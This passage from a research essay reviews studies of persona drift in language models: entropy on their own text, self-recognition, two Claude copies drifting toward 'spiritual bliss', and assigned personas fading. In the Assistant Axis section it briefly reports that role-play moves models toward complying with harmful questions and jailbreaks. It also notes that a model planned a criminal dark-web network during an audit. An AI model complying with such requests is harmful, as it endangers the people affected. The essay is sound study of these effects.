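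Yang and colleagues also tested whether models commit to a line of reasoning. They cut off a model's answers to exam questions after 25 or 200 tokens and sampled new endings. Accuracy dropped sharply, and they concluded that departing late from the original path is harmful. But if the new endings come from the same distribution as the old ones, average accuracy can't change, by the law of total probability. Unless the drop was due to chance, it must come from a difference in procedure, such as the choice of answers to cut or the sampling settings.

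### What changes after post-training?

Instruction tuning usually lowers entropy, sometimes too far. Cao and colleagues found one exception in the Llama 3 family, where instruction tuning seemed to increase the gap between entropy and log loss, although they suspect a fault in how their software split text into tokens. This matters because G. and Lindsey ran most of their experiments on a model from this family, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

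G. and Lindsey report that post-trained models' predictions have three to four times less entropy on their own text than on other text. The gap looks larger in some comparisons. Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on web text, but those texts also differ in format and subject.

In a fairer test, Llama read answers to the same 20 prompts, such as "How do vaccines work?", written by itself and by four other assistant models. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, whether they appeared as an Assistant's turn, a user's turn or plain text. The Assistant format lowered it further. The base version of Llama had almost the same entropy on each model's answers.

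G. and Lindsey had all five assistants read one another's answers to check whether Llama's were simply easier to predict. Each assistant had its lowest entropy on its own answers, which couldn't happen if one model's answers were the easiest for all of them to predict.

The effect grew with model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at around 70 billion.

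#### When in training does it appear?

G. and Lindsey followed one model, OLMo-3-32B, through the three stages of its post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of replies, one preferred to the other. In the last stage, it receives rewards for answers that a program can check.

The base model's entropy did not differ between its own text and other models' text. After supervised fine-tuning, entropy was lower on the model's own text in the Assistant's turn but higher in the other two formats. After preference optimisation, it was lower in all three formats, and training on checkable answers widened the gap.

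The first two stages don't require a model to practise on its own output, so the effect doesn't depend on experience of acting and seeing the consequences. G. and Lindsey suggest instead that training makes the model more confident about Assistant text. Its own replies then contain fewer surprising tokens, which makes its next predictions more confident still.

The training stages may matter differently in other models. Yang and colleagues measured how much predictions narrowed overall in story writing, without comparing authors. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, supervised fine-tuning reduced the effective number of next tokens by 42.3% and preference optimisation by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, preference optimisation had the larger effect, 25.6% against 14.9% for supervised fine-tuning.

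### How does surprise affect the next prediction?

To test the chain reaction, G. and Lindsey fixed a context, added one token and measured how entropy changed. They tried tokens ranging from the likeliest to much less likely ones. Let H be the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it, and S the token's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of its probability. The results roughly fit a straight line:

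(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β

Entropy, H, is the average surprise under the model's predicted distribution, so S − H measures how much more surprising the token was than average. The slope a was similar for the base model on web text and for the post-trained model both on web text and in a chat. A surprising token made the next prediction less certain, and an unsurprising one made it more certain.

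The intercept β was near zero on web text for both models but strongly negative in the chat format, where entropy fell even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected.

When a model samples the token, S equals H on average, so the first term averages zero. If the line fits, β is therefore the average proportional change in entropy when the model reads back its own token. An ideal Bayesian can also have a slightly negative β. For Hero and Rogue at even odds, a warm turn lowers entropy by 5.4% and a cold turn raises it by 3.0%, which gives a = 0.14 and β = −0.02.

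A strongly negative β can't persist for long, because a β of −0.3 at every token would reduce entropy by 97% in ten tokens. G. and Lindsey measured the chat condition only at the start of the reply, using 20 prompts. In the middle of a web page, the next word is about as hard to predict as the one after it, so β should be near zero. At the start of a reply, however, the first word may settle the form of the sentence and make the second easy to predict. An experimenter would need to repeat the measurement throughout the reply to find out whether the post-trained model gains confidence from its own ordinary words.

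#### Steering

An experiment by G. and Lindsey supports a causal link between surprise and entropy. They grouped the network's activations by how surprising the latest token was and averaged each group. They then pushed the activations in layers 0 to 39 towards one of these averages while the model read an unchanged text. Pushing towards low surprise lowered the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing towards high surprise raised it.

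Entropy can also be read from a pattern in the activations, but steering along that pattern across a range of 0.93 nats changed output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats. The network therefore seems to use a signal of how surprising the last token was when it sets its confidence. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference between a model's own text and other text comes from this signal.

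### Does the model choose a topic before it starts?

G. and Lindsey also gave Llama eight open-ended prompts, such as a request to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 replies to each at temperature 1. For every prompt, the post-trained model chose its most common topic much more often than the base model did. They describe this as committing to a topic before the first word.

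Until the first token is sampled, the network performs the same calculation in every run, so "committing" to a topic before then can't mean picking one at random, as the coin picks between Hero and Rogue. At most, the prompt can make one topic very likely from the outset. If several topics are still possible, the sampled words determine which one the model writes about.

In a second experiment, they began the model's answer to the open question with "Haggis is" and compared its continuation with those that followed the same opening after a request to describe haggis. In all eight subjects, the post-trained model's entropy was higher after the open question, where the opening clashed with the topic the model would probably have chosen. The base model showed the opposite pattern.

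The activations for the user's message also reflect the preferred topic. When somebody else had written the start of Llama's answer, Llama could often report this if asked. G. and Lindsey then replaced the stored activations for an open prompt with those for a prompt about a specific topic, without changing the answer. In each of the eight subjects, this at some point made the model wrongly report that the start of its own answer had been inserted. The model apparently compares what it wrote with what the prompt had led it to favour.

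### Is this ordinary learning about the speaker?

Learning who is speaking makes a reader more confident, but the information limit restricts how much. Over a whole text, not knowing that k is the speaker adds at most −ln P(k) nats of surprise, because the mixture gives the text at least P(k) times the probability that k gives it. For a speaker with a prior probability of one in a million, the maximum is 13.8 nats.

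For models with around 70 billion parameters, the gap between their own text and other models' text was 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token, or 30 to 120 nats over a 300-token answer. The comparison is rough, because the limit concerns surprise and the experiment measured entropy. But a gap this large suggests that the models aren't just gradually identifying the author. They seem to have learned to predict their own Assistant's writing in much finer detail than other assistants' writing. In the mixture, training has changed what one of the speakers would say, as well as how likely that speaker is.

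A fall in entropy within one text needs the same caution. Suppose entropy starts half a nat above its final level and declines steadily over 200 tokens. The excess adds up to 50 nats. If the reader were learning only who the speaker is, that would require more than 10²¹ equally likely speakers. But the reader also learns the text's topic, structure and line of argument, so an excess too large to come from identifying the speaker doesn't prove that the model updates wrongly.

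Another author's text can shift a model's average belief even when the model's own samples leave it unchanged. A difference between the model's responses to the two kinds of text therefore doesn't show persona drift, which would require its average belief to move on its own text.

On average, a token can't carry more information about the speaker than its own entropy. The first turn by Hero or Rogue carries 0.086 nats of this information, but half of the tokens in Llama's chat replies had an entropy of 0.02 nats or less, so they can hardly change an ideal reader's belief about the character. Most of the remaining evidence must come from the few places where the reply could easily have gone another way.

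### The Assistant as a standard of comparison

If post-training gives a model unusually detailed knowledge of one character, that character might also affect how the model judges the others. G. tested this by asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to play 22 personas, from a librarian to a dragon. Each persona wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles. Llama then read the summaries, either as one of these personas or as the plain Assistant, and said whether it had written them.

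Each persona was more likely than any other to claim its own text, with an average probability of 78%. The mistakes were asymmetric. Llama claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 97% when playing a pirate, but claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 30% when playing a dragon.

The difference between the plain Assistant's entropy on a persona's text and the persona's own entropy on it was a good predictor of how often the Assistant claimed to have written that text. The correlation across the 22 personas was −0.81. The Assistant usually claimed the librarian's summaries and almost never the pirate's.

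The same measure failed for distinctive characters such as the pirate and the dragon. A better predictor was how much lower the character's entropy was than the Assistant's on the same text. G. also tried each of the 22 personas as the baseline in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive characters, the Assistant ranked in the top three of the 23 candidates. For characters close to the Assistant, it ranked between 15th and 22nd.

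G. suggests that the model considers only two possible authors of the text, the current persona and the Assistant. This would explain why the pirate claims the dragon's text as its own. Suppose the pirate would write a given sentence with probability one in a thousand, the dragon one in ten and the Assistant one in a million. With equal priors, comparing only the pirate and the Assistant gives a 99.9% probability that the pirate wrote it. Including the dragon reduces that to about 1%.

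The evidence for this mechanism is correlational. When G. used the pattern to predict the judgements of a persona left out of the analysis, the predictions had a correlation of 0.47 with the actual judgements, and their error was 22% smaller than from always guessing the average. The effect is real but leaves most of the variation unexplained. If the mechanism is right, a model playing a character has a poor list of alternatives and could mistake any unusual voice for its own.

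### Enaction or familiarity?

G. and Lindsey interpret their results as a shift from simulation towards "enaction". In their view, a base model predicts characters from the outside, while a post-trained model treats the Assistant's words as its own actions, which will shape what it reads next. Such an agent has a reason to keep its predictions narrow, because random choices would disrupt its plans.

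A simpler reading is that the model becomes good at predicting Assistant text because post-training exposes it to so much of it. The model's own replies are the purest examples of that style, so they are easy to predict, as familiar text is regardless of who wrote it. The persona selection model would fit this reading, since the Assistant could remain one simulated character among others, the one the network predicts best.

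Several results support the explanation that a model has lower entropy on its own text because the style is familiar. When G. and Lindsey told all five assistants to write as pirates, each still had its lowest entropy on its own pirate text. Within Llama, entropy was lower when the same persona wrote and read the text, and lowest when that persona was the default Assistant. Familiarity with a style would produce this ranking. Yang and colleagues also let a small post-trained model supply single words whenever a large base model was unsure how to continue. The base model soon became much more confident, which suggests that it could already write predictable assistant-like text once a few words prompted it to.

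Whether a model judges a text to be its own depends on more than how easily it can predict the text. Ackerman and Panickssery found that Llama3-8b-Instruct could reliably distinguish its own writing from human writing, while its base model couldn't. They think the chat model draws on its exposure to its own outputs during post-training. G. found that the larger Llama had very low entropy on famous passages, such as Shakespeare, but almost never identified them as its own.

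That result counts against familiarity as an explanation of what models report, but not of their entropy. G. and Lindsey found that the two rely on different mechanisms. Llama's report about an inserted beginning didn't change when they altered only the part of the activations that represents entropy and surprise, but altering everything else reproduced the full effect. In G.'s study, Llama was also about as willing to claim a base model's summaries as it was to claim its own, which suggests that its reports depend partly on whether it could have written a text.

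The best evidence for enaction comes from Llama's internal representations. G. and Lindsey kept the chat format fixed and replaced the Assistant's turns with ones from a much smaller Qwen model. Llama then represented entropy and surprise along almost entirely different directions. But the smaller model's replies were also less familiar to Llama, so this comparison doesn't separate the two readings either.

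A decisive test would control for familiarity by comparing the model's own replies with replies by other authors to which the model assigns the same probabilities, token by token. If familiarity is the whole explanation, the difference in entropy should disappear. If the difference remains, the model is responding to something else about its own text. G. and Lindsey also note that they used simple prompts and models well behind the frontier, and that agents constantly mix their own words with documents and tool output. Nobody yet knows whether the effect persists when the author changes every few lines.

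## Do observed persona drifts break the rule?

Most reports of persona drift come from conversations, where the author changes with every turn. To tell whether such a report contradicts the cancellation result, we need to know who wrote the text, how probable the final character already was after the opening prompt, and whether the quantity the researchers tracked should stay constant on average. Most of the studies had other aims, so they rarely answer all three questions.

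### Two copies of Claude

The best-known case comes from the 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them a minimal prompt such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend towards from many starting points, and said it emerged without intentional training.

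The 90–100% figure describes what the copies talked about, not how their conversations ended. In the published examples, the copies raise the subject in their first messages, so it hardly drifted. The later move from philosophy to bliss is a real change in tone, but the model may have given it a high probability from the outset, like the turn of the Rogue who opens with a courteous greeting. As with the nine conversations in ten discussed earlier, only a separate measurement of the model's predictions could reveal a mismatch, and Anthropic reports no such measurement.

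Anthropic also ran conversations that the copies could end at any point. These conversations ended after about seven turns, typically after the expressions of gratitude and before any bliss. Much of the spiritual phase may be what the model writes when a finished conversation has to continue. People rarely go on talking for twenty turns after they have said everything, so the training text has few examples of what comes next. As with characters whose habits change partway through, the tone could shift without changing belief about the speaker.

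Claude also reached this state in automated audits, where it had a task or role, sometimes a harmful one. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of those interactions. An ideal Bayesian that gave the blissful character a 13% chance after such openings would reach the state just as often. In the published example, Claude starts by planning a criminal network on the dark web and ends with Buddhist-style verse. If this is a drift, it is from a bad character to a serene one, the opposite of what Nardo predicted.

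### Different models end in different places

For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic repeated the experiment with several models, running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. In half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations, the main topic was the conversation itself, and in half of Mythos Preview's, it was the model's own uncertainty.

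The models also ended their conversations differently. Claude Opus 4.1 reached spiritual bliss in 32% of its conversations, but no model from the 4.5 generation onwards did. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended 66% and 57% of their conversations, respectively, by exchanging single emoji. Mythos Preview ended 55% of its conversations in a coherent but circular discussion of why it couldn't end them, which fits the idea that these late stages come from conversations the models have no way to leave.

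If reading their own words pushed models toward a particular kind of character, we would expect these models to end up in similar places. They don't, so the direction of drift must depend largely on how Anthropic trained each one. That training could have given each model a different prior over characters, or a different fault in how it writes or reads. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since either would make where models tend to end up vary from one version to the next.

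Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for the same pattern across companies in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*. Two copies of a model debated each of 20 controversial topics, such as zoos or tuition-free college, usually for 20 turns. They converted every reply into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, subtracted the average for the topic, and compared where each model's debates ended.

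Ko and Geiping's main score is the average squared distance between a model's endings and those of its nearest rival, divided by the spread of the model's own endings. They treat a score above 1 as a sign that a model has its own region, and all eight models score between 1.50 and 4.08. But the score can never be below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups of points always includes the first group's own spread, so the division gives 1 plus something positive. Two models whose endings had the same distribution would score 2, and four of the eight models score less than that.

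The better evidence is a clustering test, in which endings grouped by model slightly more than chance would produce (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1) and did not group by topic. So the models differ on average, but each model's endings are spread widely. For five of the eight, the endings on different topics were further apart than the first replies had been, whereas an attractor in the usual sense would have pulled them together. For Claude Opus 4.5, which ran for only ten turns, the spread grew 2.6-fold.

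Two checks make the differences between models more convincing. Ko and Geiping normally told the debaters to support or oppose a proposal, so they also ran conversations in which both copies were neutral discussants, and the models still separated. They also repeated some debates three times with different random seeds, and the repeats ended in comparable regions.

The repeats matter because lock-in alone would lead different runs to different characters whenever several were likely at the start. Similar endings suggest either that one style was already very likely or that something pushed the runs towards it. Three repeats are weak evidence, though, because if a style had a 60% chance at the start, all three runs would end in it 22% of the time.

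#### Does each copy exaggerate the other?

One popular explanation of the bliss state, which Ko and Geiping credit to the blogger Scott Alexander, is that each copy reflects its partner's tendencies slightly more strongly, so small biases compound. This would be a directional fault, like the urn that squares its counts. Ko and Geiping's results give little support to this as a general explanation. After each turn, they asked the models to rate their agreement with statements about the topic from 1 to 5. In the neutral discussions, each model settled at its own level instead of becoming increasingly extreme. Opinions about zoos may behave differently from warmth or gratitude, so the explanation could still be right for Claude Opus 4.

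### Why two copies are not one writer

When two copies of a model talk to each other, each receives the other's replies as user turns, even though the same model wrote them. The model predicts different text for user turns than for Assistant turns. So even if both copies sample perfectly from their predictions, half of the text in each context comes from a distribution that the copy reading it didn't predict.

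Suppose a model assigns equal probability to being Hero or Rogue and predicts that users will answer in kind. It predicts a warm user turn 50% of the time if it is Hero and 30% if it is Rogue, or 40% overall. A warm turn then raises the probability of Hero to 62.5%, and a cold one lowers it to 41.7%. If real users are warm 40% of the time, the average stays at 50%. But here the partner is another copy of the model, which writes as the Assistant and is warm 60% of the time, so the average probability of Hero rises to 54.2% after one turn. The gap between the predicted and actual rates of warm turns then widens as the copies become more certain they are Hero. At full certainty, each copy predicts a warm turn 50% of the time, but its partner writes one 80% of the time.

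The drift formula from earlier applies here, with the unexpected frequencies coming from the partner. Warmth then increases steadily without any error in updating or tendency to exaggerate.

Real models can often tell that a supposed user is a model. In another experiment in the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic had four Claude models imitate users' messages from coding sessions and then try to tell the imitations from the originals. More capable models were better at spotting the imitations, and this ability had improved faster than the ability to write convincing ones. An assistant may have lower entropy on its own writing even in the user's position, but text that is easy to continue can still be very unlike what the model expects a user to write.

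#### A two-sided test

In a clean test, a program would give one model an opening and let it write the rest of the transcript, including the user's turns. The program would sample every token at temperature 1, without discarding unlikely tokens, and would never change the label on a turn. Each possible continuation would then appear as often as the model predicts.

To track the model's belief about the character, the experimenter saves the transcript at the opening and again after, say, 10, 20 and 30 turns. Each time, the experimenter adds a question about the character to a separate copy of the transcript, records the probabilities of the possible answers, and discards the copy, so the question never enters the conversation. A second set of runs uses two copies of the model in the ordinary way, with the same opening and the same questions.

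If average belief stays level when one model writes both sides of the conversation but moves when two copies talk to each other, the drift comes from the mismatch between the user the model expects and its actual partner. If average belief moves in both cases, the cause is either how the model reads its own text or the questions used to measure belief. The users the model imagines don't have to be realistic for this test, because their turns still come from the model's own predictions even if the Assistant's traits appear in them, as in the coin-flip experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

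### When users lead the model away

When someone else writes the user's turns, the expected persona can shift without breaking the rule, so the question is whether it shifts more than those turns justify.

*The Assistant Axis* measures drift inside the network. Lu and colleagues had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 characters and recorded their activations. The researchers then subtracted the average activation for the fully role-played characters from the average for the default Assistant. The resulting direction runs from ghosts, bards and hermits at one end to consultants and reviewers at the other.

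They then had another model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Each simulated user had a backstory and a topic. The models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing help, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. All three models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three other models played the user.

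The latest user message predicted 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and less on its earlier position, though they note that the message itself depends on the conversation so far.

Even a model with no memory of its earlier character could produce both figures. Suppose the latest message accounts for 65% of the variation in position and the rest is random. If successive messages were unrelated, the latest one would account for about a third of the variation in the change in position. But a person discussing a bereavement in one message will probably still discuss it in the next. If the effects of successive messages have a correlation of about 0.56, the latest message accounts for 10% of that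 variation, as in the experiment.

On this reading, the average moves because the users' messages become more personal or philosophical and the model answers each in a fitting voice. The messages that came before the least Assistant-like replies included demands that the model describe what it feels like to be itself. Two copies of Claude ask each other this kind of question, so each may be drawing less Assistant-like replies from the other, as these simulated users did from Qwen and Llama.

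The measured drift could have other explanations. Each point on the curves averages only the conversations that lasted that long, so the average could move because the calmer conversations ended earlier. A projection onto the axis also need not stay level when belief does, as explained earlier for log-odds.

The position matters for behaviour. In Qwen, Lu and colleagues used a first turn to put the model into one of the 275 roles and then asked a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the Assistant, the more often the model complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. In a separate experiment, they prevented activations from moving too far from the Assistant's end of the axis, which cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without hurting performance on standard tests. But moving away from the Assistant along this axis doesn't mean moving towards a villain.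 An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, and only the demon is much more likely to give harmful answers.

### When the transcript belongs to another model

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied far longer texts. They collected 57 real sessions of people working with coding agents and gave 23 models one of them, a Claude session with 1,242 user turns. At 12 points in the session, they copied the context, asked questions such as which programming language the model liked best, and discarded the copy. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless filler of the same length and structure.

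The models tended to say they had no preferences after the filler, but were more likely to name a favourite after the real session. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much the answers resembled a standard assistant's, 17 of the 23 models dropped by at least 0.30 points. In a later extension to newer models, Claude Opus 5 dropped by 1.20, GPT-6 hardly changed, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

An ideal reader would change its predictions too. The session shows an assistant working with a developer for hours, and a model continuing the transcript should treat this as evidence of how that assistant talks. Ding and colleagues point out that the 23 models were reading a transcript they had not written and that drift on each model's own text "remains untested". Their comparison with filler also measures the difference between two contexts, not a change from the model's belief at the start of the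 session.

The timing of the effect is evidence against gradual feedback. Across all 57 sessions, the effect was already present at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. Shuffled and unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the exact history mattered little. These results look more like a model recognising a kind of document than a character growing stronger with every reply.

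When a coding agent's context fills up, the program replaces older text with a summary, which Ding and colleagues call compaction. Over 169 compactions in these sessions, the average effect on the drift was −0.03 points, too small to count as a change by the standard the researchers had set in advance, so losing the original wording did not measurably move the model toward or away from the Assistant.

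The drift was also reversible. An exchange of about 78 tokens brought nearly all of the models back close to the top of the scale. The exchange states outright that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which is new evidence about the answer the user wants. A few words of such evidence can outweigh hours of talk about code.

The size of the average drift is uncertain. The main judge, a language model, estimated it at 0.165 points across all sessions, but scores from five judges of different model families disagreed on whether it was positive or negative. The scores agreed more on which models drifted most.

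### When an assigned character fades

Characters that users assign challenge the rule more directly. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested three models in three versions each: told to be sarcastic, told to be cold and impersonal, and left in their default state. Every version of each model answered the same 100 scripts of 100 user messages, which gave 90,000 replies. A model whose scores agreed fairly well with human ratings scored each reply on 7-point scales for traits such as harm, empathy and human-likeness.

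The table gives the average distance, in points, between a persona's scores and the scores of the same model's default replies to the same messages, early and late in the conversations.

| Model | Sarcastic persona | Cold persona |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

In all six cases the model moved back towards its default. Sarcastic models became more polite and cold ones became warmer. This is a real drift in the average, but its direction is opposite to the one in *The Assistant Axis*, where models moved away from the default, so a general tendency for characters to turn bad can't explain both.

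Several features of the experiment might explain the return. The sampling temperature of 0.7 is unlikely to be one of them. Applied to whole turns, it would raise an 80% chance of a sarcastic reply to 88%, so it should help a well-established persona last.

The fixed scripts are a more plausible influence. Every persona received the same messages, so the user never reacted to an insult. A user who keeps chatting pleasantly after a sarcastic reply provides evidence that the assistant isn't really hostile, and a model that gives this evidence much weight will become less hostile. The program also dropped the oldest turns from long conversations, including the first examples of the persona.

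Gemini had the same scripts, temperature and system for dropping old turns, yet its sarcasm barely changed, so these conditions alone aren't enough to erode a persona. The models may differ in which characters they treat as plausible. When Reani and colleagues separately asked them to play a harmful persona, Gemini complied in all 100 trials, while GPT-4o mini refused or overrode the instruction in all 100.

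#### Does the instruction lose its weight?

An older explanation is that the network gives relatively less attention to the opening instruction as the conversation grows. In 2024, Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) summarises the suggested cause as this attention decay.

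In Bayesian terms, the default persona is the prior, and the instruction is strong evidence for an unusual character. Suppose the prior odds are 99 to 1 for a polite assistant, and the instruction favours a sarcastic one by 10,000 to 1. The sarcastic character then has a probability of 99%. If the instruction later counts for only half as much on a logarithmic scale, it favours sarcasm by just 100 to 1, and the probability falls to 50%. At a quarter of the weight, the probability is 9%. Underweighting the instruction in this way would pull any unusual character towards the default, whether it began as too rude or too cold. But the model's own sarcastic replies are also evidence for the sarcastic persona, so this drift happens only if the instruction fades faster than that evidence accumulates.

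Leins and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two smaller models play students with marked ADHD symptoms in 1,200 conversations. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them written by a partner model, and four judges rated the symptoms every four turns. Repeating the full persona description reduced persona drift by 35–38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22–27%.

Repeating the instruction on a fixed schedule reduced drift by more than a third. That is substantial, because the character spoke 14 times and the instruction was repeated only three times, each time for a single reply before it disappeared from the context. The remaining drift therefore doesn't rule out a fading instruction as the only cause. The most successful method reduced drift by 87% by giving the character feedback from a separate model on which symptoms it was under-expressing or over-expressing. A correction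 like this works whatever the cause, so its success doesn't show what caused the drift.

Leins and colleagues left out mild and default personas because those drift very little. The fading account predicts this, since a persona already close to the default can't move much closer to it.

### Persistence without direction

A model that has just refused a request is more likely to refuse the next one, which is easy to mistake for drift. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how long such behaviour lasts. They gave models a series of similar questions and recorded after each answer whether the model had refused, made something up, or given in to the user's opinion. They then added the probability that a behaviour present in one answer continues in the next to the probability that a behaviour absent from one answer stays absent in the next. The sum is 1 if the last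 answer has no influence on the next. It averaged 1.31, and was almost 1.6 for refusals.

For a perfect updater, the chance of repeating a warm turn and the chance of repeating a cold turn also add up to more than 1. With Hero and Rogue at even odds, a warm turn has a 0.67 chance of being followed by another, and a cold turn has a 0.50 chance. The sum is 1.17, although the average chance of warmth never changes. The sum treats both states alike, so it can't show whether behaviour is drifting towards warmth or coldness. To find a direction, researchers would have to check whether the behaviour becomes more common between the early and late turns.

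Some of the persistence could also come from the order of the questions. Simhi and colleagues placed similar questions next to each other, so even a model with no memory would refuse several dangerous requests in a row. Shuffling the questions weakened the persistence, but that would happen whether the cause was the conversation history or the question order. Asking each question in a separate conversation and checking how often neighbouring answers still matched would distinguish the two. The models also always chose the most likely token, so their replies were not samples from the distributions they predicted.

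### Training a model on its own outputs

Feedback can also act through training, when each generation of a model learns from text written by the previous one. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, misanthropy or a mystical "bliss" persona, then repeatedly trained new copies on the latest model's outputs. The traits usually faded or held steady. In training on free-form documents, only 12 of 270 runs strengthened a trait by 15 points out of 100, and small changes in the amount of data could remove the effect. But traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme, when Roe and colleagues kept training the same model to prefer its own recent answers to those of the original model. This training should produce drift, because it rewards whatever distinguishes the new model from the old one instead of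 just returning samples at the frequencies the model gave them. The growth mostly disappeared when each round started again from the original model.

### What each finding can support

A result counts against the rule only if the model's own unaltered samples shift an average that should have stayed level.

| Study and finding | Condition left unmet | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on Claude Opus 4: most free conversations reach spiritual themes | Each copy reads the other as a user, and the starting probability is unknown | This model often ends there when it has no way to stop |
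| Anthropic, on later Claude models: topics and endings vary by model | The same | Training strongly affects where self-conversations end |
| Ko and Geiping: models have broad end regions of their own | The same, with only three repeats of selected debates | Styles differ by model, even with neutral roles |
| *The Assistant Axis*: models leave the Assistant in therapy and philosophy | Simulated users write half of the turns, and the projection need not track probability | Some kinds of message reliably draw models out of the default |
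| Ding and colleagues: models sound less like assistants after long coding sessions | Another model and its user wrote the text | Models adopt a register from what they read, and do so early |
| Reani and colleagues: sarcastic and cold personas return to the default | Fixed user scripts, altered temperature and lost context | A real directional drift in conversation, which varies by model |
| Leins and colleagues: assigned symptoms fade, and reminders slow the loss | A partner model writes half of the turns | Instructions may lose weight as a conversation grows |
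| Simhi and colleagues: behaviour tends to continue | Questions from datasets, no random sampling, and no measure of direction | Persistence, which a perfect updater also shows |
| Roe and colleagues: traits rarely grow over rounds of training | The feedback changes the model's weights, not its context | Reusing a model's outputs doesn't by itself strengthen its traits |
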